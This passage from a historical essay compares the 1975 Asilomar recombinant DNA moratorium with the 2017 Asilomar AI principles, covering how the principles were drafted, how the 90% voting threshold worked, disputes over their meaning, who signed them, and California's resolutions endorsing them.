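| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and bacteria or viruses that multiply poorly outside |
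| High | Making a very virulent germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested weak hosts |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | No experiments |

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. For the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. Grace wrote that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on research.

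### Why the moratorium held

Scientists gave up fairly little by waiting. The 1974 letter covered only two types of experiment and left the rest of molecular biology unrestricted. A meeting was planned for early the following year, so researchers who complied were putting off some of their work for months without giving up their careers.

Cheating would also have brought little benefit. Scientists earn credit by publishing, and Fredrickson observed that those who make a discovery can usually be counted on to announce it. An experiment kept secret would have earned no credit, and publishing it would have revealed the breach to the people who reviewed grants and papers, so inspectors were unnecessary.

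Laboratory workers would have been the first to catch anything they made, so reckless researchers bore some of the risk themselves. This resembles the second version of the two-laboratory game, where racing alone is worth less and mutual trust can be enough for both to hold back. Trust was easier because the field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one conference centre. Grace lists the size of the field among the factors that seemed to matter, along with the cooperation of funders and the risk of legal liability.

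Public funding mattered more once the guidelines were in place. The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw support from anyone who broke the rules. This is the kind of penalty that changed the laboratories' best move in the first version of the game. The NIH had no such power over private companies, but they followed the guidelines voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025).

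Money was already entering the field, though. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought to patent a key technique. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that if this had come out in time, the conference would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly. It's hard to say whether the pause would have survived three more years of commercial interest.

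The feared epidemics never came. Imperiale and Casadevall, who admire the conference, think its participants greatly overstated the danger of monstrous microbes. Fredrickson objected to judging the scientists by what they could not have known, and that seems fair. Even so, the moratorium is good evidence that researchers can stop, but not that stopping averts disasters. It changed the conditions under which scientists developed the technology but did not prevent it, and a large industry followed.

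### Self-government or policy made in private

Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the conference had set standards that let geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health. The National Library of Medicine likewise describes the guidelines as an effective way to avoid trouble while leaving researchers as free as possible.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". Forty years later *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, broadened this criticism. It argued that experts at Asilomar reduced a question about society's future to the risks that experts know best, and so required everyone else to defer to them. The conference hardly touched on ecology, and it left out patents, farming, and the difference between a laboratory bench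 and a factory. Those subjects later became central to the fight over genetically modified crops. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of the 2017 AI principles, cites Shobita Parthasarathy's *Governance Lessons for CRISPR/Cas9 from the Missed Opportunities of Asilomar* (2015) for the view that the Asilomar model wasted a chance to deal with social concerns democratically.

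The two camps largely agree on what happened. Berg thought the conference succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. An article excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports a consensus that it succeeded only because the organisers deliberately narrowed the questions to safety. The camps disagree about whether reaching agreement justified narrowing the questions.

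The scientists worried that outsiders would stifle their research. For several years after 1975 they faced hearings, lawsuits and bills in Congress, though no national law resulted. Some towns around Boston made local rules instead of waiting for Congress. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that these rules ended up helping the commercial biotechnology industry to operate there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. One region can't settle the matter, but its experience counts against the view that public involvement would have ruined the science.

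In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the 1975 conference, organised a follow-up meeting that included many of the original organisers as well as philosophers, historians and officials. Blue and Hogan report that participants thought the old model no longer suited new technologies. Opinion about biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, assurances about containment had failed to calm people who objected to genetically modified food on other grounds, and scientists now had commercial interests that made self-regulation hard to trust. The participants wanted a wider range of people involved before a technology came into use.

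Organisers had a chance to try this at the fiftieth anniversary. In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents, including artists, activists, and Indigenous representatives, met at Asilomar. They discussed subjects from bioweapons to community ownership of laboratories and issued 27 documents called "entreaties". A text needed support from only about a tenth of the participants to be published. The low threshold kept minority views in, but it also meant that signatories never had to settle their differences. Two entreaties on using biotechnology in conservation mostly set out the arguments on each side.

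Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares who promised what at the two meetings. In 1975 scientists made a commitment about their own work, which the NIH could turn into rules. Those who signed entreaties in 2025 were asking others to act, so regulators had no commitment to ratify. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 meeting, since many who attended had no laboratory work to restrain, and Cobb, who took part, regards the entreaties as beginnings. It still supports Berg's point about narrow agendas. If the 1975 meeting had also taken on patents, farming and war, it might have been more democratic but agreed on much less.

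Hurlbut was skeptical of the anniversary celebrations. In a January 2025 article in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argued that scientific self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has led to distrust.

### Embryos, weapons and crops

Some of the same scientists called for restraint again when gene editing made it practical to alter human embryos. In March 2015 eighteen authors, including the 1975 organisers Berg and David Baltimore, recommended steps to "strongly discourage" attempts to produce children with inheritable changes while society debated the matter, according to Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015). In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

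The 1975 scientists could replace a ban with safety levels because their experiments could be contained in a laboratory, but an edited child cannot be. A single determined researcher broke the norm against editing embryos. Even then, some leaders of the field were reluctant to legislate. Baltimore, who had chaired the international summits on gene editing, said in April 2019 that making rules was "probably not a good idea" (quoted in a talk by Hurlbut, 2019). Governments have been firmer, and Cobb notes that such editing is illegal in most countries. The researcher was sentenced to prison, so the breach shows a failure to discourage him more than a failure of law. Mechanize's founders could also argue, as they did about cloning, that embryo editing gives no country a quick advantage.

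Biological weapons are a harder test because armies might want them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. It has 188 parties but no provision for verification. The Soviet Union joined but ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. According to Cobb, members of its friendly delegation at Asilomar were involved. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility and killed 66 people, as the Hoover Institution recounts. Jacobsen (2026) reports in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War* that Baltimore later admitted he and his colleagues had "somewhat naively" believed that everyone kept to the treaty.

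Imperiale and Casadevall reply that in fifty years there has been no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty may deserve some credit, although generals may also dislike weapons that can infect their own side. But it clearly did not stop a government that wanted to cheat. This is the outcome in the table of scores where A slows down and B races, except that A does not know that B is racing.

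Genetically modified crops are a civilian technology that was slowed after it went on sale. American regulators approved them with little public debate. Abroad, protesters destroyed research plots, shoppers boycotted the food and governments restricted imports, which led to a case at the World Trade Organization. No conference of experts decided on this resistance. The crops spread widely in some countries and much less in others, so discovering how to make them evidently did not determine how widely they would be used. A determinist can fairly reply that ordinary crops are a good substitute. It is also far from clear that the resistance was wise, since American policymakers regard decades of use as proof that the crops are safe.

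### What AI has in common with these cases

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) draws encouragement from a more recent reversal. For fifteen years, he writes, people treated smartphones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers' mental health, and American school districts began to ban phones. He concludes that people can sometimes change a technology that seems fixed. But the bans limited where people used phones, and manufacturers kept making them. The example supports limits on AI in classrooms or hospitals better than it supports a halt to building stronger models.

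Cobb also rejects the idea that technology is inevitable, but he is gloomier about timing. He thinks people must decide before a technology becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI it is already too late to do much until the harm becomes overwhelming. He prefers the example of "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from molecules with the opposite handedness to natural ones, which dozens of leading researchers warned against before anyone had made them. He seems to overstate the point, since people restrained both the crops and the phones after companies had made a lot of money from them. But they did so by limiting sale and use, and nobody persuaded the developers to stop.

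Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in that a few organisations do the leading work and their heads know one another. Some of those heads also believe the technology could endanger them personally. Grace wrote in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led efforts to address the risk, whereas eminent biologists had led the moratorium. That difference has shrunk now that the chief executives of leading AI companies are asking for a slower pace.

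Funding and secrecy, however, make AI harder to restrain than recombinant DNA research was. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so no single funder can set conditions as the NIH did. A company can also profit from a method it never publishes, whereas a biologist in 1974 had to publish to benefit. An AI agreement would therefore need inspections, which the biologists could do without and the drafters of the weapons treaty left out.

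The hazard is also harder to define. Berg's committee could name two types of experiment, and any competent biologist could tell whether a planned experiment belonged to either. Developers asked to pause work on dangerous AI have to decide which training runs count. They also lack an equivalent of Brenner's feeble bacteria, an agreed technical safeguard that would let most of the work resume. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting its ban but names nobody to judge when developers have met them, whereas the 1974 signatories said who would meet to reconsider their pause and roughly when.

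## How the 2017 Asilomar principles were written

The Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in January 2017 with a vaguer aim than Berg's committee had. According to the institute's account of the drafting, the organisers wanted to "discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". Nobody had paused any work, and no particular experiment was in dispute.

The meeting followed the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. It began with a two-day workshop for researchers whose work the institute had funded, followed by a larger conference of two and a half days (Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and one of the organisers, thought the best thing about the event was how far research on AI safety had come since Puerto Rico (Conn, 2017, *Bart Selman Interview*).

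The seven-member scientific organising committee included people from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the conference and spoke at it. Sam Altman sat on a panel about law. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists him as president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and a co-founder of OpenAI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, sat on a panel about technical research.

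Conn lists 157 people, including organisers, as either in the group photograph or missing from it. The list omits Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who gave a talk. Blue and Hogan correctly describe the meeting as invitation-only but mistakenly put attendance at over 1,000. The size matters because the attendees were also the voters, so ninety per cent of them meant about 140 people rather than 900.

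### From old reports to a final survey

Well before the conference, the organisers compiled their long list of opinions from existing reports, looked for places where the opinions overlapped or could be simplified, and turned those into a first set of principles. This method favours ideas that several reports share, so an unusual proposal from a single report would probably have been less likely to be included.

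Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, thought this was a good way to work. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he compared the result to a meta-analysis, a study that pools the findings of earlier studies. Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had all recently published their own ideas, and he thought somebody needed to consolidate them.

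The organisers then surveyed the attendees for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list heavily before the meeting. Participants in 2017 therefore had more warning than those in 1975, when Stanley Cohen protested that he was voting on words he hadn't seen.

At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list and wrote detailed comments. They produced some new principles, better versions of old ones and, in several cases, competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. They kept the 23 that at least 90% supported.

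If 150 people answered that last survey, sixteen objectors were enough to keep a principle off the list. In its account, the Future of Life Institute did not report the tallies, how many proposals went into the survey, or which ones failed. Readers therefore can't tell from the account whether the conference voted down bolder proposals or never received any. The institute also did not name the people who wrote the first draft.

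The form of the question also matters when a principle has rival versions. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer one wording and 40 prefer another. If they must choose one, neither wording gets near 90% and the principle is dropped, even if nobody objects to the idea. If they can say whether they would support each wording, both may pass. The institute says it measured support for each version, which sounds like the second method. That method also avoids the problem with the order of votes described earlier, since no version has to beat another, but the organisers must choose when two versions pass.

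### At the tables

The blogger Scott Alexander attended, although he had told the organisers that he was unqualified for any AI conference. His Slate Star Codex post, *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*, describes a lunch session where each table was supposed to discuss the principles, perhaps reword them, and decide which to support. He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch a roomful of geniuses debate them.

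The discussions differed widely from table to table. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's, explaining the moral ideas behind each suggestion and leading everyone to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends told him that elsewhere some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became emotionally invested in it. His girlfriend reported that people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

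Alexander writes to amuse, and most of what he knew about the other tables was hearsay. But Gizmodo also reported that discussions were often contentious, and the competing versions suggest disagreement too. A persuasive moderator can bring one table to agreement within an hour, which reveals little about what other tables think. The final survey partly checked for this, because participants also had to vote on wording from other tables.

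In his best-known remark about the conference, Alexander wrote that it did a great job of convincing everyone that everyone agreed on the value of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He added that it did this "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He wasn't talking about the votes on the principles, but his remark is a reason to interpret those votes carefully too.

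To explain how this worked, he describes a well-received talk about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. The speaker mentioned a junior researcher who had hidden his study of the subject from his professor, and who later learned that the professor had been studying it in secret too. In a case like that, a public meeting shows people that others share their interest, because they can see each other applauding. But applause can also mislead a sceptic, who can't tell how many people are clapping only to be polite and may decide to keep quiet. A survey is better than applause at finding sceptics, particularly if the answers are private, but the institute doesn't say whether they were.

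Outsiders can't check much of this because participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017) quotes Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, as saying that the rule gave people the freedom to share ideas. It also left a thinner record than that of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which sixteen journalists attended.

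### The 23 principles

The organisers sorted the principles into three groups. Numbers 1 to 5 concern research, 6 to 18 ethics and values, and 19 to 23 longer-term issues. The table paraphrases the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

| No. | Name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research goal | Researchers should aim for beneficial intelligence, not "undirected intelligence". |
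| 2 | Research funding | Money for AI should come with money for studying how to use it well, including in law, economics and ethics. |
| 3 | Science-policy link | AI researchers and policymakers should have a constructive exchange. |
| 4 | Research culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust each other and be open. |
| 5 | Race avoidance | Development teams should cooperate so that they don't skimp on safety. |
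| 6 | Safety | AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they run, and provably so where feasible. |
| 7 | Failure transparency | People should be able to find out why a system did harm. |
| 8 | Judicial transparency | An autonomous system involved in court decisions should give reasons that a competent human authority can audit. |
| 9 | Responsibility | Designers and builders have a responsibility to shape the moral consequences of advanced AI. |
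| 10 | Value alignment | The goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should reliably match human values. |
| 11 | Human values | AI should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. |
| 12 | Personal privacy | People should be able to see, manage and control the data they generate. |
| 13 | Liberty and privacy | Applying AI to personal data must not unreasonably reduce people's liberty. |
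| 14 | Shared benefit | AI should benefit as many people as possible. |
| 15 | Shared prosperity | The wealth that AI creates should go to all of humanity. |
| 16 | Human control | People should choose whether to hand a decision to AI, and how. |
| 17 | Non-subversion | Those who control very advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes that a healthy society needs. |
| 18 | AI arms race | Nobody should start an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. |
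| 19 | Capability caution | Without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. |
| 20 | Importance | Advanced AI could change life on Earth profoundly and deserves matching care and resources. |
| 21 | Risks | Efforts to plan for and reduce the risks of AI must match their expected impact. |
| 22 | Recursive self-improvement | AI designed to improve or copy itself rapidly must be under strict control. |
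| 23 | Common good | Developers should build superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and for everyone's benefit. |

The table adds actors that the original often leaves out. For instance, the principle on superintelligence begins "Superintelligence should only be developed" but doesn't specify who would develop it or who would judge whether the developer met the condition. Only three principles use the word "must": those on liberty and privacy, risks, and recursive self-improvement.

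Race avoidance is the principle closest to the two-laboratory example. Under it, development teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Slate Star Codex recounts participants discussing two teams equally close to superintelligence, both of which will probably skip the safety tests because there is a large prize for getting there first. The principle describes the outcome in which both laboratories hold back, but it adds no inspections or penalties that would make holding back the better choice. It also doesn't call for anyone to slow down, as long as the safety work gets done.

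Lin doubted the cooperation would happen by itself. He told Conn there was no AI community to cooperate, only a mix of programmers, roboticists, data scientists and others with no shared training or licence. Doctors and architects have codes of ethics because it is clear who is a doctor or an architect. Most participants were also American or European, and they realised they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers who might help to defuse a race.

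Value alignment is the principle that designers should make highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Future of Life Institute that robots will try to optimise whatever people tell them to, so people need to ask for the right thing. She didn't expect robots to revolt. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle to also cover systems that leave the final decision to a person. Yampolskiy thought "value alignment" was a fancy way of saying that people should keep control of their machines.

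Matching a machine's values to people's is a different project from keeping it under human control. A machine could share its owner's values and be impossible to switch off, or obey every order from an owner with terrible values. Lin told Gizmodo that people at the conference often discussed how to match AI to human values but seldom asked what those values were.

The human control principle gives people the choice of "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Read literally, it would let them delegate everything if they chose to. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, expected people to give up some decisions but wanted them to choose carefully which ones. He once sat for an hour in traffic stopped by a mudslide while Google Maps kept showing a trip time of 48 minutes. He eventually ignored the directions and took a roundabout route home.

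Lin thought the amount of control people need depends on the decision. If a driver swerves by reflex and hits another car, most people will call it an accident. If a self-driving car does the same, the harm begins to look premeditated, because its makers programmed or trained it in advance. So delegating the decision can change who is to blame, even if the car moves the same way.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. The Asilomar principle on this requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to a rapid increase in quality or quantity. It permits such systems and doesn't define "strict". At the workshop before the conference, a panel debated whether self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. The word "could"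 lets people with any of these opinions support the principle, since someone who expects no takeoff can regard it as a rule that will never apply.

Under the common good principle, superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles. He pointed out that without a common set of values, someone has to judge whose ethics to follow, and everyone will recommend their own.

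### One wording and several meanings

Afterwards the Future of Life Institute interviewed participants about individual principles. *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, published by the institute, lists fifteen of these interviews. Weld, Yampolskiy and Lin had all signed, so their interviews are good evidence of how supporters disagreed but not of why anyone refused to sign.

Because experts disagree, the capability caution principle asks people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence was an immediate danger. He worried that this would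 distract people from job losses and from terrorists misusing AI.

Yampolskiy supported the same sentence because he wanted people to prepare for superhuman AI. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He said people should likewise assume that AI will become as capable as possible, and "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape".

Yampolskiy's reading goes further than the text. Not assuming that AI has a limit is different from planning as if it had none, and neither implies that superhuman AI is coming soon. Weld accepted only that we should not assume a limit, and objected to a message about timing that he thought was implied. The institute's own explanation was closer to Yampolskiy's reading. In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) interprets the principle to mean that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits for now.

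That article also includes a reading with nearly the opposite purpose. Yampolskiy saw a reason for caution in not assuming upper limits, but Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM, didn't want people to assume them because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be.

The principle on risks, which asks for efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", divided people in a similar way. Yampolskiy reasoned that nothing could matter more than extinction, because even a small chance of it has an enormous expected impact when multiplied by everyone it would affect. Weld endorsed the principle, asking "How could I disagree?", but didn't think people should spend much time on existential risk. Lin distrusted the multiplication. He imagined a catastrophe that had a 0.000001% chance of happening but would affect everyone in the world, and warned that the large numbers would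 "break the formula".

The probability in his example, 0.000001%, is one in 100 million. Multiplied by the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, it gives 75 expected deaths, which is serious but doesn't outweigh everything else. The figure grows much larger if it also includes people who would otherwise live in the future. A trillion of them would add 10,000 to it, and some philosophers count far more than a trillion. So signatories could agree that efforts should match the expected impact and still disagree about its size by many orders of magnitude.

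People supported the shared prosperity principle for different reasons, but they could all vote for the same tax. Yampolskiy thought all jobs would disappear. Weld expected many people to lose their jobs and inequality to grow, while Yoshua Bengio, who leads an AI institute in Montreal, thought a more equal world would be less likely to misuse AI. People who agreed on the wording of the capability caution principle, however, could easily want opposite policies.

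Aguirre defended the vagueness. Asked about the first principle, on beneficial intelligence, he told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He thought the important thing was to get developers thinking about the consequences of their tools as well as how to make them better and faster. That is a reasonable aim for a first attempt. Vague wording also suits a 90% threshold, since people are more likely to vote for a principle they can read in several ways.

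Weld doubted that the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons could have any effect. An arms race takes at least two sides, he said, and each can blame the other while improving its own weapons. A rule such as "no state shall deploy weapons that choose their own targets" would at least make it clear who had broken it, but might well have got less support.

He also told the Future of Life Institute that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing, partly because some principles seemed much more important than others and the list didn't show it. As described, the survey asked whether people supported each principle, so it produced a set of approved principles without a ranking. Some of them can conflict, and the list doesn't indicate which should take priority. If a laboratory discovers a method that lets AI improve itself quickly, the principle on research culture favours openness,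 while the one on self-improvement favours strict control.

### What 90% support can hide

According to the Future of Life Institute, each of the 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. This doesn't mean that 90% of participants supported all 23. CSER wrote more loosely that AI leaders and scholars had "developed and agreed" the principles.

Suppose, for illustration, that exactly 90% of participants supported each principle, since the votes on each one may not be public. If the same 10% objected every time, then 90% accepted the whole list. But if each principle had entirely different objectors, ten principles would be enough for everyone to have rejected one, and nobody would have accepted the whole list.

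Dissent may also have been independent, meaning that rejecting one principle made a person no more or less likely to reject another. The chance of a person accepting all 23 is then 0.9²³, or about 9%, which is about 13 people in a room of 150. The average participant would object to 2.3 principles.

The result is sensitive to the level of support:

| Support for each principle | Share accepting all 23 if dissent is independent | Smallest possible share accepting all 23 |
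|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0% |
| 95% | 31% | 0% |
| 98% | 63% | 54% |
| 99% | 79% | 77% |

The last column assumes that the groups objecting to different principles overlap as little as possible. If each of the 23 principles had 98% support, 2% of attendees would object to each, so at most 46% would object to at least one. Each principle would need nearly 98% support to guarantee that a majority accepted the whole list.

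People who rejected one principle were probably more likely to reject others. Weld had much the same worry about capability caution as about the principle on risks, and someone who disliked one of the longer-term principles may well have disliked others. If one tenth of the room rejected all the research principles, a different tenth all the ethical ones and another tenth all the longer-term ones, each principle would have 90% support and 70% of the room would still accept all of them. Many principles may also have had far more than 90% support. Overlapping dissent and higher support are both reasons to think 9% is too low, but nobody can say by how much without the votes.

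The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the general problem of combining judgments. For example, three people might vote on whether AI will surpass humans and whether such AI would be hard to control. If Ann believes both, Ben only the first, and Cara only the second, a majority accepts each statement. But if they vote on whether both are true, Ben and Cara say no, so the group contradicts itself although none of its members does.

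In 2002 List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the difficulty entirely. They considered procedures that work for any combination of consistent opinions, treat all members alike and apply the same rule to every statement. When the statements include two claims and their combination, as in the example, no such procedure can always produce complete and logically consistent group judgments. A high threshold can avoid some contradictions, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

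A group that accepts each of the 23 Asilomar principles is logically committed to the combined statement "all 23 principles are right", even if few of its members believe it. The contradiction stayed hidden because, as far as the institute's account shows, the survey covered the principles one at a time. The organisers could have added a question about the whole list, much as Berg called a vote on the whole statement in 1975, but in such votes people may accept a passage they dislike to save the rest.

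Weld had concerns about the wording of many principles, but he signed because he thought the spirit was right and that it was important to move forward. Someone who rejects two of the 23 principles can still sensibly sign the list. A signature is therefore better evidence that a person approved of the list on balance than that they agreed with any particular principle.

### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute let anyone sign the list. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to CSER. Soon afterwards Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300, including 880 AI or robotics researchers. The total has since reached 5,720, including 1,797 researchers, so the researchers' share fell from about 38% to 31%. The institute doesn't date the latest total. It gives the open letter's publication date as 11 August 2017, though the principles were public by January.

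Many future leaders of the field signed, including Hassabis, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Bengio, Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, also signed. Even if everyone on the conference list signed, they would make up less than 3% of the total, so nearly all the signatories endorsed wording they had no chance to vote on.

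## What became of the Asilomar principles

On 1 February 2017 Bill Hibbard, who writes about the safety and ethics of AI, explained why he would not sign the principles. The Future of Life Institute had invited him to Puerto Rico in 2015 but not to Asilomar.

### Hibbard's refusal

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard (2017) argued that the two principles on transparency were too narrow, since one applies only after an AI system has done harm and the other only in court. He wanted developers to tell everyone the purpose and means of every advanced system, because he expected such systems to affect people in ways too subtle for them to notice. Many internet services are free because clients pay to put persuasive messages in them, some of them political. Hibbard feared that the same business model would be applied to talking machines that keep people company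 all day. He thought the personal privacy principle wouldn't help, because it doesn't let people control how companies use their data.

He also thought vague principles made openness more important. Sharing the benefits of AI could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for those who own the machines. If developers work in secret, the public has to trust them to choose a better interpretation.

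Hibbard expected people to object that publishing methods would help anyone who wanted to build dangerous AI. He answered that data was harder to get than algorithms, and that governments could find secret projects by the processors and electricity they use. His point about data looks weak now, since in November 2026 Anthropic withheld details of what was speeding up its research, partly for fear of showing other developers how to go faster. But the objection doesn't apply to his demand for openness about purpose, because a company can disclose what a system is for without disclosing how to build it.

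Hibbard believed that he or either of two like-minded colleagues could have argued for a transparency principle if the organisers had invited them. The proposal might still have failed, since companies had trade secrets to protect and a small minority could block it.

### Who was not in the room

Blue and Hogan object more broadly to the guest list, naming six absent critics of the industry: Emily Bender, Meredith Broussard, Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Safiya Noble and Meredith Whittaker. They argue that the meeting turned attention towards speculative catastrophes, gave the public no say in the agenda, and strengthened the industry's hold on how society governs AI. They blame the agenda on longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to people in the distant future and so to preventing disasters that could end humanity.

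Some of these absences are easier to notice in hindsight. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, published their best-known study, on errors in commercial face recognition, in 2018, the year after the Asilomar principles. Blue and Hogan also point out that the six did not sign the list, but they were not excluded from signing, since anyone could.

The text of the principles supports the complaint better. None of the 23 mentions discrimination or bias, though the word "rights" in the human values principle may cover them. The word "fair" appears only in the research funding principle, in a question about legal systems. But only five of the principles belong to the longer-term group. The rest include privacy and the use of AI in court, which were already practical concerns in 2017.

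Blue and Hogan criticise industry's role in the 2017 meeting by quoting Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 conference it copied. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". The 2017 meeting was a poor match for Berg's model, since Google, Microsoft and IBM all had people on its organising committee. This doesn't show that the companies wrote the list to suit themselves. Giving people control of the data they generate, for instance, would have cost some of them a lot of money if enforced.

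### The case for starting with developers

The organisers' best reply is that somebody had to go first, and that an early statement about how to build AI had to start with the people building it. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* reproduces Patrick Lin's remarks to Gizmodo, in which he described the difficulty as setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". The attendees were also more mixed than at most AI conferences. One told the Future of Life Institute that it was unusual to see so many leading economists and ethicists alongside the technologists.

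That is a fair defence of a first draft, but this draft became the final version. The institute invited the public to sign the list rather than amend it, and the 23 principles that Californian lawmakers considered in 2023 were unchanged from 2017.

The organisers can also say that the meeting made AI safety a respectable subject. Slate Star Codex's story of the student and the professor who hid the same interest from each other suggests that some researchers felt unable to discuss it before. Blue and Hogan, who regret the principles' influence, also credit them with helping to set the agenda for later lists. The meeting and its principles probably had some effect, since critics and organisers agree that they did.

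It is harder to say how much Asilomar did to get people talking about AI's risks. The Puerto Rico conference had come first, and AI improved enormously in the following years, which would have started people talking anyway. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in 2023 that alarm about AI had gone from taboo to mainstream since the institute's open letter that March calling for a pause. If the taboo lasted until then, Asilomar can't have done much to remove it among the public. It may have done more among researchers, but most of the testimony comes from people who had accepted an invitation to a conference on making AI beneficial, and they were probably already willing to discuss the subject.

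### California's two resolutions

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting the principles. He told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them and that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had endorsed them. So at least one legislator took the signatures as a reason to act. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors for the resolution. The Assembly passed it on 25 June, and the Senate passed it on 30 August by 39 votes to none.

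California's legislature adopted the principles by concurrent resolution, which only expresses the opinion of the two houses and imposes no legal duties. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles set no enforceable rules.

California's legislature adopted the Asilomar principles by resolution in 2018. Five years later Assemblyman Josh Hoover introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. According to CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly passed it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, and it went no further.

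The 74 votes are weak evidence of enthusiasm, because the Assembly passed the text on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial items that members approve without debate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) lists no organisation for or against it. Lawmakers may not have read the principles closely. Hoover's statement to the committee named fairness among the ethical principles in the measure. The committee's analysts wrote that the measure did not specifically address the threat of extinction, although the principle on risks mentions "existential risks".

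On the day the Senate sent ACR 96 to committee, the state filed a different AI resolution that both houses had passed. It backed the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and committed the legislature to examining and implementing the blueprint's principles (LegiScan, *SCR 17*, 2023). Unlike the Asilomar list, the blueprint includes protection from discrimination by algorithms. The legislative history does not explain why one resolution passed and the other stalled, but by 2023 lawmakers had a choice of principles to support.

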